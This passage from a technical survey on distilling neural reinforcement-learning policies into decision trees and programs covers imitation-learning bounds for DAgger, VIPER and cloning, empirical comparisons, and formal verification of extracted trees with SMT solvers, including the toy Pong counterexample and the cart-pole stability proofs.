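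For a deterministic oracle and n recorded episodes, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the lost return is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the highest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The table compares this with the standard bounds for the other methods. Each bound is the listed factor times log|Π|/n, leaving out constants and δ, and all three assume realizability.

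| Method | Factor | With R = T = 200 and u = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, counting disagreements | RT | 40,000 |
| DAgger | uT | 1,000 |
| Cloning, logarithmic loss | R | 200 |

The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. The imitator and the oracle are in the same states until they first disagree. An episode is therefore equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control, so the error measured on the oracle's recordings does not grow in the imitator's own episodes. Only episodes with a disagreement lose anything, and each loses at most R. Foster and colleagues then show that, under realizability, minimizing the logarithmic loss reduces the probability of a disagreement at a rate of 1/n that does not depend on T.

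This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a 1% error rate per step lost 114 of 200 steps. At that rate, 87% of episodes contain a disagreement. Under the new result, the error rate would fall below 1% if the class contained the oracle and the record were long enough.

The bound can still require many recorded episodes. Consider trees with three tests and four leaves, where each test compares one of four variables with one of 100 thresholds and each leaf holds one of two actions. There are 400³ × 2⁴ such trees, about a billion. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 2 points after about 20,000 recorded episodes. Recording that many is feasible in a simulator and involves no on-policy querying.

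Foster and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any imitation method, with or without querying, there is a realizable task in which the expected loss is at least of order T/n, even though the class contains only two policies and a single mistake adds at most 1 to the loss. No querying method can therefore beat logarithmic-loss cloning on all realizable tasks. Querying can still help on some tasks, or when the learner fits a separate policy for every time step, as forward training does. The second case does not apply to VIPER, which uses a single tree at every step.

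In experiments on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the cloned policies worse. The imitator was a network with the same architecture as the oracle, so it could represent the oracle's policy exactly (realizability).

### Why a small tree usually falls outside this result

Networks often separate actions along sloping boundaries, which a tree's one-variable tests can only approximate. Suppose two state variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the network pushes right whenever their sum is positive. A tree can approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase by cutting the square of states into vertical strips and putting one threshold in each. With five strips, the tree has ten leaves and chooses the wrong action in 5% of states. Reducing this to 0.5% takes 50 strips and 100 leaves, and no finite number of leaves eliminates the error. More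 state variables usually make the problem worse.

Realizability can hold in some cases. In a puzzle with finitely many states, a large enough tree can match any deterministic network exactly, and some networks may use simple thresholds in the states that matter. But the strict size limit that makes a tree readable also makes realizability unlikely.

Without realizability, the logarithmic loss is of little use for choosing among deterministic trees. A deterministic tree assigns zero probability to every action except the one it chooses, so a single disagreement with the record makes its loss infinite. If no tree in the class matches the whole record, they all have infinite loss and can't be ranked by it. Trees whose leaves hold probabilities avoid this, but their bounds depend on how small those probabilities can get.

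When cloning measures error by counting disagreements instead, Foster and colleagues show that an unavoidable error rate ε adds a term RTε to the bound. If the return R can be as high as T, this term is again T²ε, and it is tight in general. The result that suggests querying is unnecessary therefore applies mainly to imitators as expressive as the network, so the quadratic bound remains relevant for small trees.

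### Representational benefits of interaction

Foster and colleagues identify another benefit of interaction, which is unrelated to long horizons. In their two-step example, the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, while the correct second action is easy to learn. A cloned policy has to reproduce the complicated pattern, because the expert's record doesn't show what to do after a first action the expert would not have taken. With querying, the learner can take a poor first action, ask the expert what to do next and learn to correct the mistake. DAgger then needs a handful of episodes, while a cloning method restricted to the given class may need more episodes as the first step becomes more complex.

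Foster and colleagues give a similar example for feedback on values. If the expert reveals how good each action is in the states the learner reaches, the learner can sometimes match the expert's return very quickly, even where plain DAgger would need a lot of data. Adding the same values to a fixed record does not help. VIPER has access to this kind of information, although it reduces the Q-values to a single weight per state. Foster and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived, and the examples show only that such advantages are possible, not how common they are.

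Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn the second idea into an algorithm called OVI. The learner's class must contain the expert's Q-function but need not contain the expert's policy, and OVI observes only the expert's actions, not their values. In each round, it looks for the candidate Q-function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, then shifts the learner towards actions to which this function assigns high values. They prove that OVI succeeds with a number of queries that depends on the size of the class of Q-functions, and that no method using only recordings can do this efficiently under the same assumption.

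The experiments covered four standard control tasks. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 neurons and got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI performed well even at 2. On-policy querying thus did not prevent DAgger from doing worse when the policy class was too small, because DAgger still trains the learner to copy the expert's actions.

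It is unclear whether this would hold for trees. A tree with a single test got a perfect score on Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole variant, but a tree that had to output the value of every action could need many leaves to approximate a smooth function. OVI is also a poor choice for building a stand-in for the expert. In a synthetic task, it matched the expert's return much faster than DAgger did, but only DAgger's episodes gradually came to resemble the expert's.

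### Recent theory on classes that lack the oracle

The general theory of misspecification, where the class does not contain the oracle, is less encouraging. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the whole episodes that the learned policy and the expert produce. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common. When cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the learned policy's distance from the expert can exceed that of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows with T. If the best policy's distance is 0.001 and T is 200, the cloned policy's distance may be of order 0.2.

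An offline method that compares the probabilities of entire episodes avoids this growth, but it is too slow for most policy classes. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits one step at a time can avoid it in general. This includes forward training, which collects data on-policy. The proof uses a class with a separate policy for every step and a best policy that is off by only 2^−T, so its relevance to a single small tree is uncertain. Still, it shows that on-policy data alone may not be enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour as a whole.

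*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* restates a result by Jia and colleagues that concerns return instead. For classes of up to 2^T policies, there are tasks in which finding a near-optimal policy takes either about as many queries to the expert's Q-function as there are policies in the class, or that many to the simulator. For the class of three-test trees, that could mean a billion queries. This is a worst case, and real control tasks have structure that makes them easier, but proving a stronger guarantee would require specifying that structure.

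Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much realizability matters for language models. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to imitate the improved one, which guaranteed that the student could represent its teacher. Students trained on recorded answers matched the teacher on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, and querying the teacher on the student's own answers gave no further gain. Students trained on recorded answers from outside their model family fell well short.

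They trace part of that shortfall to a limit that exists even for a single decision. An expert may rarely take the actions that a restricted student can learn. For example, suppose a network nearly always avoids obstacles with a precise swerve that no program in the class can produce, and brakes only 1% of the time. A record of 100 obstacles would contain about one example of braking. If the learner can instead query the probability that the network assigns to braking, it gets that information whenever it tries to brake.

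Zhang and colleagues prove that on-policy querying can work despite a large mismatch between student and expert, provided the expert's preferences among the actions the student can take agree with the reward. A tree extractor could use these preferences, which plain DAgger discards.

### Outside every bound

DAgger's and Q-DAgger's bounds limit an average over the states that the extracted policy reaches, so they do not guarantee agreement in any particular state. With 200-step episodes, an error rate of 0.01% allows one disagreement in every 50 episodes. These disagreements may all occur in one rare state, where the tree would then be wrong every time. The bounds limit how much reward this loses on average, but they do not cover safety requirements that the reward leaves out.

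The bounds also do not guarantee agreement in the states that the oracle visits. If the loop has 80 rounds and the oracle controls only the first, the states from that round have a weight of 1/80 in the class error. A policy could be wrong in all of them, match the oracle in every other state and still have an error of only 1.25%. Such an extreme case is unlikely in practice, because the trees' later episodes usually pass through many of the same states. Still, a bound on property transfer has to start from an error rate on the oracle's own states.

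Finally, the bounds hold only for the dynamics and starting states used in the loop, because these help determine which states the tree reaches. If someone fits a heavier pole to the cart, the tree will reach different states and the same wrong push may do more harm, so ε and u from the old simulator no longer apply. Even an exact copy of the network may fail with the heavier pole, because the network has never balanced it.

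## How much on-policy querying helps, and what a small policy cannot express

DAgger's guarantees do not establish how much return on-policy querying adds for the small trees and programs that people extract in practice. The effect was extreme in the NDPS experiment, where no program could finish a lap without on-policy querying, but that experiment covered one search method on two tracks. In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues used roughly 40,000 small policies, mainly to measure readability but also to compare ways of fitting them.

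### Cloning and querying on an equal budget

The comparison covers 16 tasks. Eight are classic control problems such as cart-pole and LunarLander. Four involve controlling the simulated robots Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The other four are the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Seaquest, in a version that gives the positions of on-screen objects instead of pixels.

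Kohler and colleagues fitted 15 kinds of policy: a linear rule, ordinary decision trees in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes, oblique trees (whose tests can combine variables) in the same five sizes, and neural networks in four sizes from 2×2 to 16×16. The table shows how many times they repeated each method.

| | Classic control | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 50 | 10 | not run |
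| DAgger | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Q-DAgger | 50 | not run | 5 |
| Labelled states per run | 50,000 or 100,000 | 50,000 or 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Policies obtained | about 35,000 | about 5,000 | about 400 |

DAgger splits the budget of labelled states equally among its rounds, so it gets as many labels as cloning, but for different states.

Kohler and colleagues scaled each policy's return so that random actions score 0 and the network scores 1. For each group of tasks, they then averaged the middle half of the scores (the interquartile mean) across all tasks and policy classes. They present the results as plots without exact values. DAgger did better than cloning in the two groups where they ran both methods. On classic control, the extracted policies almost always matched the network. On MuJoCo and Atari, they fell short of it on average, even with the best method for each, DAgger on MuJoCo and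 Q-DAgger on Atari.

The advantage over cloning may be an underestimate, because the loop returned the last policy instead of the one that did best in validation. DAgger's theorem guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good. Cloning has a single round, so this choice doesn't affect its result.

The shortfall on robots and games is harder to interpret, because the average includes four-node trees and 2×2 networks that nobody would expect to control a walking robot. Some fairly readable policies reached the threshold for solving Pong (14 points) or HalfCheetah (a return of 3,000), but none solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict how readable a task's policies would be, measured by the time to compute an action and by code size. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for computation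 time and 36% for code size.

No policy class was best in every environment. Small networks tended to do best on classic control tasks, and trees on Atari games. The least readable policies failed to solve Pong, perhaps because more complex policies are more likely to overfit.

The table has no cloning runs on Atari, so we can't estimate the effect of querying there. The classic-control runs also don't isolate the effect of cost weighting, because Q-DAgger used only DQN oracles, which output Q-values, while DAgger also used PPO oracles, which do not.

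### Whether weighting makes trees smaller

Q-DAgger's lead on Atari is relevant to VIPER's main claim that weighting states by how harmful a mistake would be gives much smaller trees. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024) did not find this advantage when it tested its own method, INTERPRETER, with and without the weights.

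INTERPRETER runs ten rounds of 10,000 states each, fits an oblique tree with a limited number of leaves in each round, keeps the tree with the best return and converts it to Python. On classic control, weighted and unweighted trees of the same size reached similar values of Q-DAgger's loss, even though only the weighted trees were trained on it. On the original Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes also scored about the same on average. Bastani and colleagues had used their own implementation of Pong.

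Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, without testing them:

- **Poor Q-values.** The Atari oracles were PPO networks, so the weights came from log-probabilities, which can be a poor substitute for Q-values.
- **Oblique tests.** In Pong, the right move depends largely on the paddle's height minus the ball's height. An oblique tree can test this in one node. An ordinary tree needs many, so it has more to gain from weights that tell it where to use them.
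- **A limit on leaves instead of depth.** Under a depth limit, CART keeps splitting every impure group until it reaches the limit. An unweighted tree can then grow hundreds of nodes that copy harmless movements. Under a limit on leaves, both trees end up about the same size.

The weights may also differ. VIPER uses V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), but the 2024 paper's formula replaces V(s) with the average of Q over the actions. Suppose the average is unweighted and a game has six actions, each with a Q-value of either 10 or 0. A state with one good action then gets a weight of 1.7 and a state with five gets 8.3, even though the tree is more likely to choose a bad action in the first. VIPER would give both states a weight of 10.

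One experiment could separate the three reasons by extracting Pong trees with and without weights for every combination of accurate Q-values or log-probabilities, ordinary or oblique tests, and a limit on leaves or on depth. If the weights helped only with accurate Q-values, for example, the first reason would be right.

The quality of the Q-values might explain why the 2024 and 2025 comparisons differ. The limit on leaves cannot, since it was the same in both. In the 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues used Atari oracles that were DQN networks with real Q-values, and found that Q-DAgger did best. That result is weak evidence, because each method had only five repetitions and the average covers all the policy classes. The 2024 tests on classic control did include DQN oracles, but those networks had not finished learning, so their Q-values were probably poor too.

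### What a test can express

Each test in an ordinary tree uses a single variable, so the tree is axis-aligned and needs a staircase of tests to approximate a sloping boundary. INTERPRETER adds the difference between every pair of variables as a new variable that CART can test. For example, the player's position minus its previous position gives a speed, and the player's position minus the ball's gives a distance, so the extra tests are still easy to understand.

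On Atari, no axis-aligned tree came close to the network at the sizes that Kohler and colleagues tried, but a 64-node tree that used these differences matched or beat the network in six of eight games.

However, splits on the difference between two variables can only represent boundaries with one slope. The cart-pole rule that Vasic and colleagues extracted gives each of its four variables a different weight, so a tree that can only subtract one variable from another still needs a staircase of splits to approximate it.

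The number of differences also grows with the square of the number of variables. Seaquest has 172 variables in the 2024 version, which gives 14,706 differences. CART ran out of memory, so Kohler and colleagues removed variables that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. This left 54 variables and 1,431 differences.

For the robots, 64 nodes were enough to match the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but not on Walker2d or Hopper. A tree with 64 nodes has about 32 leaves, and each leaf holds one fixed set of joint forces, so the tree can output only about 32 different sets. The same limit applies to HalfCheetah, which has as many joints to control as Walker2d. The results probably differ because Walker2d and Hopper can fall over, which ends the episode, while a clumsy movement only slows the other two down. In DAgger's bound, u is larger for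 the robots that can fall.

Trees also failed on Tennis, where none with up to 64 nodes matched the network, but their size may not have been the problem. Kohler and colleagues then extracted two 32-node programs, one for when the player is above the net on the screen and one for when it is below. A rule that switched between them based on whether the player's vertical position was greater than the opponent's did better than the single 64-node tree.

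That rule is a difference between two variables, so INTERPRETER could have used it as the first test of a single tree. The combined program is also about the same size as the 64-node tree, so a better tree of roughly that size existed and the loop did not find it. CART chooses the first test for its immediate effect on purity, and dividing the court in two may help little until later tests handle each half. Adding nodes is one remedy for such a failure, but a better search might work without them.

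If the policy class contains the oracle, extraction can be exact. Kohler and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program had five tests and matched the rule in every state.

### The best small tree may be a poor imitation

When the class of trees does not contain the oracle, the tree that copies the oracle best may not get the most reward. In the corridor example, suppose the tree has a single leaf and can only repeat one action. "Always left" copies the oracle more closely but gets no reward, while "always right" gets almost as much reward as the oracle.

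On-policy querying would not lead CART to the better tree. Even if the "always right" policy chose the actions, the network would label all but one of the visited states "left", and a tree fitted to those labels would go left. The class error ε_N would not identify the better tree either, since it measures only how well the best tree in the class copies the oracle.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid imitation by searching directly for the tree with the highest return. Their method, OMDT, uses a variable x(s, a) for how often the policy takes action a in state s, where each step into the future counts a little less by a factor γ. A solver maximises

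Σ_s Σ_a x(s, a) · R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward, subject to the condition that for every state s

Σ_a x(s, a) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_s′ Σ_a P(s′, a, s) · x(s′, a).

Here p_0(s) is the probability of starting in s. The condition requires the policy to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Maximizing return under this condition alone would give the best policy of any kind. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables for the tests and leaves of a tree of fixed depth, and forces x(s, a) to be zero unless the tree chooses a in s. The solver computes an upper limit on the return of any such tree, so given enough time it can prove that its tree is the best.

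Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small problems, using trees with at most seven tests. VIPER's teacher was an exact optimal policy with exact Q-values, so its failures cannot be due to a badly trained network. After two hours, OMDT had the better tree on eight problems, VIPER on two, and they tied on three. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the unrestricted optimum.

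| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and a step may carry it sideways. On the 12×12 grid, the teacher often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree used leaves to copy the teacher there, although its own route never went that way, and it had too few remaining to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT's tree used its leaves along its own route.

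On-policy querying does not prevent this, because the rows from the teacher and earlier trees stay in the dataset. New rows do not fully solve the problem either, since they are labeled with the teacher's actions, which may belong to a route that a small tree cannot follow safely.

The failure on XOR has a different cause. The agent sees a point on a plane and has to choose one action if exactly one of the two coordinates is high, and the other action otherwise. A tree with four leaves can do this perfectly, so the best small tree is also a perfect imitation. CART fails because it is greedy, choosing each split by how much that split alone improves the Gini index. Any sensible first split leaves the two actions about equally common on both sides, so the index hardly improves and CART has no basis for choosing that split.

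The results therefore reflect two weaknesses of VIPER: it aims to copy the teacher, and it fits trees greedily. Replacing CART with an exact tree-fitting method in VIPER would separate their effects, because any remaining gap to OMDT would come from copying the teacher.

In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) call this remaining difference the imitation gap and try to make direct search fast enough for larger problems. SPOT alternates between computing the value of every state under the current tree and searching for the tree that does best if those values hold from the next step on. This splits the problem into separate calculations for each state, which can run in parallel.

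With one hour per problem, SPOT scored 0.997 on a model of a wireless network with 6,825 states, and OMDT scored 0.987. On another communication protocol, with 4,093 states, SPOT scored about −0.01 alone but 0.64 when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. Xiong and colleagues did not compare SPOT with VIPER. They prove that SPOT finds the optimum if some tree in the class is an optimal policy, but in that case the imitation gap is already zero.

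Direct search is also slow on some problems. On tic-tac-toe, SPOT and OMDT both scored about −1 after an hour in SPOT's experiments, while VIPER produced its tree in 21 seconds in the earlier comparison. Both direct methods require a finite list of states and the probability of every transition. Most simulators provide neither, and even cart-pole has infinitely many states. For such tasks, imitation with on-policy querying is usually more practical, even if its best tree is worse than the best in the class.

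### Where recent agreement figures come from

Several 2026 studies report how well small policies copy their networks, or how much return they keep, and many of these policies did well without any on-policy querying. The studies include the power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds and ReShap, by Qian and colleagues. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted policies to a few carefully chosen states. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted large trees and then pruned them.

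| Study | States used for fitting | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | network's, only when a line is near its limit | tree 78.3%, forest 63.3% |
| Qian and colleagues | network's, all states from its episodes | LunarLander: tree 78.0%, logistic regression 73.0% |
| Qian and Zhao | network's, 36 or 153 selected states | 82.9% and 54.7% in two examples |
| Ringer and Tokic | network's; the tree's own for pruning | not reported |

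The random forest in the power-grid study combines the votes of 100 trees. It has 190,628 nodes, compared with 199 for the single tree, but it agreed with the network less often. Dmitruka and Freivalds think noisy labels are the likely reason. For each state, they drew three actions at random from the network's probabilities instead of recording its preferred action.

If the network gives one action a probability of 60% and another 40%, the less likely action comes up in at least two of the three draws 35% of the time. A large forest can copy much of this noise, while a tree with 100 leaves has to average over many states. There was probably a lot of noise, because at the end of training the network's choices were about as random as an even choice among four actions.

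The 15-point difference in agreement had no effect on performance. The forest and the tree completed the same number of episodes, with almost identical average rewards of 5,581 and 5,584. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always makes the same switch, so most of the tree's agreement depends on one action. If every other leaf were wrong, agreement would fall by only about ten points.

Qian and colleagues also trained without on-policy data, and their results vary widely. In the Atari game RoadRunner, trees achieved 98.9% of the return of a network trained with DQN and 102.7% of the return of one trained with PPO. In LunarLander, they achieved 81.8% of the network's return with PPO, 55.0% with A2C and 45.6% with DQN. Tree size probably doesn't explain these losses, since the researchers evaluated the trees unpruned. A mismatch between the states the network visits and those the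 tree visits could explain them, but the researchers didn't test a version with on-policy querying.

High agreement can also mean very little. In both Atari games, the A2C network took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 states in MsPacman), so a tree with one leaf matches it perfectly on those states.

Qian and Zhao query the network only in states from its own episodes. They calculate how much each input contributes to the network's output in each state, and group states with similar contributions into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they pick a state about halfway between the two and ask the network for its action there. This produces 36 states in MsPacman, which has nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18.

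A logistic regression fitted to the 36 MsPacman states agreed with its PPO network 82.9% of the time but played badly. A tree fitted to the 153 RoadRunner states agreed with its DQN network only 54.7% of the time but slightly outscored it. These figures are averages over 100 episodes, but Qian and Zhao do not specify whether the network or the extracted policy chose the actions, which affects what the agreement rates mean. None of the four studies measured agreement separately on the states visited by the network and those visited by the extracted policy.

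Ringer and Tokic followed INTERPRETER's method with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, but they describe the training data as produced by the network, which suggests cloning. The trees came close to their networks on most of ten tasks, but reached only 56% of the network's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. Kohler and colleagues had matched a network on HalfCheetah with 64 nodes. On-policy data and oblique tests may each account for part of that difference.

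To shrink a tree, Ringer and Tokic run it as the policy and count how often it uses each node. They remove the least-used nodes in batches, run the tree again, and restore them if the return drops too far. This check is necessary because a rarely used node may handle a critical state. Pruning needs no further labels from the network because it uses only the states the tree visits and the return it gets.

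On a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the full tree averaged a return of 237. The average was 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Returns varied by about 100 from episode to episode, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, the 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the full tree's return with 3% of its leaves, so most of the full tree's leaves encoded decisions that hardly affected the landing.

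## What can be proved about an extracted policy

Test episodes, like those used to evaluate the pruned LunarLander trees, cover only the states the policy happens to visit. A proof covers every state in a specified set, including rare ones that no test has reached. But it applies only to a mathematical model of the system, to one property, and often to a fixed number of time steps.

### Why trees suit solvers

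A path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a list of comparisons between one variable and one threshold, so the states that reach a leaf form a box. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, give this tree for cart-pole, which chooses a new action every 0.02 seconds:

```
if angle <= -0.014: push left
else if angular_velocity <= -0.201: push left
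else: push right
```

The last leaf contains every state with an angle above −0.014 and an angular velocity above −0.201, whatever the cart's position and speed.

Some properties can be proved by checking each leaf separately. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) checks whether a tree that controls a building's heating and cooling always acts to correct a room temperature outside the comfortable range. An algorithm computes the box of inputs that reach each leaf, finds the leaves whose boxes include such temperatures, and checks whether their setpoints comply. If a leaf fails, the tree can be edited directly.

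Most safety properties depend on what happens over many steps, so proving them also requires a model of the dynamics. Suppose the dynamics are piecewise linear, meaning that the state space divides into regions and the next state is a linear function of the current one within each region. Adding a tree only divides these regions further, with one fixed action in each piece, so the combined system is still piecewise linear. Any statement about a fixed number of steps then becomes a formula made of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not".

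An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, determines whether any numbers satisfy a formula of this kind. To prove a property, an engineer uses the solver to search for a violation. If none exists, the property holds for every state the formula covers. Otherwise, the solver returns the numbers for a specific violation, called a counterexample. Systems with random dynamics need other tools, such as the model checker that Farooq and Iqbal used for their drone teams.

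Many neural networks are piecewise linear too, because they consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. But each unit has two cases, so 100 units can have up to 2^100 combinations, while a tree with 16 leaves has 16 cases. The formula also needs a separate copy of the network for every time step, which can make the problem intractable, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out.

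### The toy Pong proof

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that VIPER's tree for Atari Pong never loses, because they had no equations for the game's dynamics. They wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state (x, y, v_x, v_y, x_p) gives the ball's position and velocity, and the position of the paddle, which moves along the bottom of the screen. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre. The ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle, which happens when y = 0 and either x ≤ x_p − 4 or x ≥ x_p + 4.

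A game that may last forever cannot be unrolled into a formula, so Bastani and colleagues prove an invariant: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within a fixed number of steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the game never ends. They assume that the ball's vertical speed is always at least 1, since a slower ball could take arbitrarily long to come down. At that speed, the ball takes 20 steps to fall from top to bottom and another 20 to rise again, so 40 steps are enough.

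Let S_1, …, S_k be the regions in which the game and the tree together are linear, and let B_i be the matrix that gives the next state in region S_i. One step of the game is then

φ_t = "for some i, s_{t−1} is in S_i and s_t = B_i · s_{t−1}".

With Y_0 as the set of states in which the ball is in the upper half, the full formula is

ψ = (φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_40 ∧ s_0 ∈ Y_0) ⇒ (s_1 ∈ Y_0 ∨ … ∨ s_40 ∈ Y_0).

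Taken literally, this is too easy to satisfy, because a ball falling from a height of 15 is still in the upper half one step later. Bastani and colleagues describe a simplification that avoids the problem. The ball starts in the upper half, moving down, and the solver has to show that it moves up at some point within the 40 steps. Only the paddle can turn a falling ball around, so this proves that the paddle was in the right place. Z3 receives the negation of the formula and searches for a game in which the ball never turns around.

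### A counterexample in a perfect tree

The oracle for this game was a network that averaged the maximum of 250 steps over 50 games. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that also played perfectly. Z3 nevertheless found a game that the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it.

A policy with such a fault can still get a perfect test score. If it lost one game in a hundred, it would finish a 50-game test without a loss 61% of the time. On-policy querying did not prevent the fault, probably because this situation came up too rarely in training for CART to give it a leaf of its own.

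The network did not lose in this case, so extraction introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

They found two repairs by examining the counterexample by hand. In one region of the state space, the tree was taking a clearly bad action that led to the miss. The first repair adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this region. The second leaves the tree unchanged and lengthens the paddle by one unit, to 4.5 units on each side. They reran the verification for each repair, and Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. Every check took less than 5 seconds.

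The first repair is more useful because engineers can rarely make the task easier to suit the controller. It also shows an advantage of trees that has little to do with solvers. Adding a test to a tree changes its action only in a chosen region, whereas retraining a network to fix one mistake can change its actions in many other states.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

The toy Pong proof covers unlimited time and uses the game's exact dynamics. Bastani and colleagues' safety proof for cart-pole is much weaker. The task was to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall, starting with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. They had no invariant for this system, so they checked only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual control period. They also replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly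 upright. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, under this approximation, the pole stays up for those ten steps.

### Local robustness

A policy is ε-robust in a state s_0 if it chooses the same action in every state where each variable is within ε of its value in s_0. This property depends only on the policy, so Bastani and colleagues could check it for Atari Pong without knowing the game's dynamics.

For a tree, the calculation finds the nearest leaf with a different action. When the pole is upright and at rest, the three-leaf cart-pole tree pushes right. The first "left" leaf begins at an angle of −0.014, and the second at an angular velocity of −0.201. The nearer boundary is 0.014 away, so the tree is robust there for any ε below 0.014.

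Bastani and colleagues computed this distance for five random states of VIPER's 769-node Pong tree. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also trained a network on the same seven inputs and computed its distances with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time. Four of these computations took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex also located the boundary only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

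Robustness is easy to check partly because it is a weak requirement. For example, a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust, even though it loses every game.

### Stability and a change of oracle

A controller is stable if the system settles at its goal from every state in some surrounding region, called the region of attraction. For cart-pole, the goal is an upright pole at rest. Bastani and colleagues found that neither the extracted tree nor the network it imitated was stable. Imitating the network more closely therefore could not have helped. The tree still had a perfect return of 200. The reward requires only that the pole stay above a certain height, so a controller can earn all of it while the pole keeps swaying.

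They therefore switched to a different oracle, an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a classical method that computes its actions from the equations of motion and guarantees stability near the goal, where those equations are almost linear. The new tree has one test and two leaves. Each leaf holds a linear function of the state, so the force can shrink to zero as the pole comes to rest, whereas the earlier controllers could only push left or right at a fixed strength.

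The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. Bastani and colleagues searched for one of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix. In 3.9 seconds, they proved stability for a region that includes every state with all four variables between −0.03 and 0.03. The proof covers only states in the leaf that contains the goal, and it uses a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

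The researchers knew of only one way to check a network's stability, which was to enumerate small cells of the state space. They ran such a method for more than ten minutes, and it verified a region with 10^−15 of the volume of the one from the Lyapunov proof.

### Smoothness and bounds for NDPS programs

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property for the race-car programs that NDPS found. The first is smoothness. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration program's last two outputs differ by less than 0.49. For a steering program, the corresponding limit is 0.11, and the readings are of position across the track instead of engine speed.

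The acceleration program is short enough to check by hand. Suppose the engine speed has been constant and then rises by almost 0.006 in one step. The term that resists rapid change falls by 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.293, and the term for the current error falls by 3.97 × 0.006, or about 0.024. If the car also leaves the middle of the track in that step, the target drops from 0.44 to 0.40, which lowers the output by another 0.161. The total change is about 0.48, just under the limit that Verma and colleagues proved. About a third of it comes from the if-then-else rule, which makes the output jump when the car crosses a threshold.

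The second property is a bound on the actions. If engine speed lies between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1, the acceleration output lies between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering output stays below 101.08 in absolute value. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are of little use in TORCS, because the simulator clips all actions to a fixed range.

Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the road, and the proofs use only the program's formula. Verma and colleagues did not verify the network, which had three layers of 600 units and some smaller layers. The largest networks in Reluplex's tests were 300 units wide.

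### Proofs in continuous time

A check at each time step can miss violations that occur between steps. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a drone that must stay inside a corridor. It can be inside every time the controller reads its position and still leave briefly between readings.

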